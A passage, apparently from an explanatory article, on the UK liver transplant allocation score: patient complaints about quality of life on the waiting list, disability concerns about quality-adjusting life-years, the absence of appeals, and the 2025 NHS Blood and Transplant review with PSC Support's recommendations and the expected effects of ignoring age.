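Some complaints concern harms that neither goal covers. In the joint response, a patient who waited more than three years describes being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa, and another made a plan to die if life got any worse. Even with perfect survival forecasts, the score would give these patients low priority if they were likely to live for years in that condition. The charities want the score to include quality of life while waiting, although they accept that it is difficult to compare between diseases.

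Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting life-years for quality can disadvantage disabled people. The risk depends on which years are adjusted. Discounting years spent on the waiting list with severe itching raises the calculated benefit of a transplant that would cure it. But a disabled person loses priority if their years after transplant are discounted because of their disability.

Meredith also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she had no way to appeal. An appeal would let doctors report facts that the 21 patient factors leave out, and repeated appeals about the same fact could show the designers what to add.

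### The review of 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's response to a draft from September describes these recommendations:

- The score should be based on need, with quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Age should not enter it as an unadjusted variable.
- One system should cover cancer, variant syndromes and other liver disease, with extra points for certain diagnoses.
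- Patients should have a way to appeal, and a tool that calculates their score.
- The scheme should have more precise objectives and a simpler formula that is easier to change.

PSC Support says the scheme failed for more than five years to make some agreed adjustments, so it wants any redesign to have the money and computer systems to respond quickly.

In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 criticism of the cancer forecasts.

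A score based on need would no longer directly estimate the life-years gained from a transplant. The ranking might change less than this suggests, because predicted survival after transplant had so little influence on the old score. Changing how the score uses age is likely to matter more. If older patients really do die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD, more of them will die on the list under a score that ignores age. Ignoring age will do little harm if the predicted difference comes mostly from how hospitals used to select patients, but death rates from before 2018 suggest that at least part of the difference is real.
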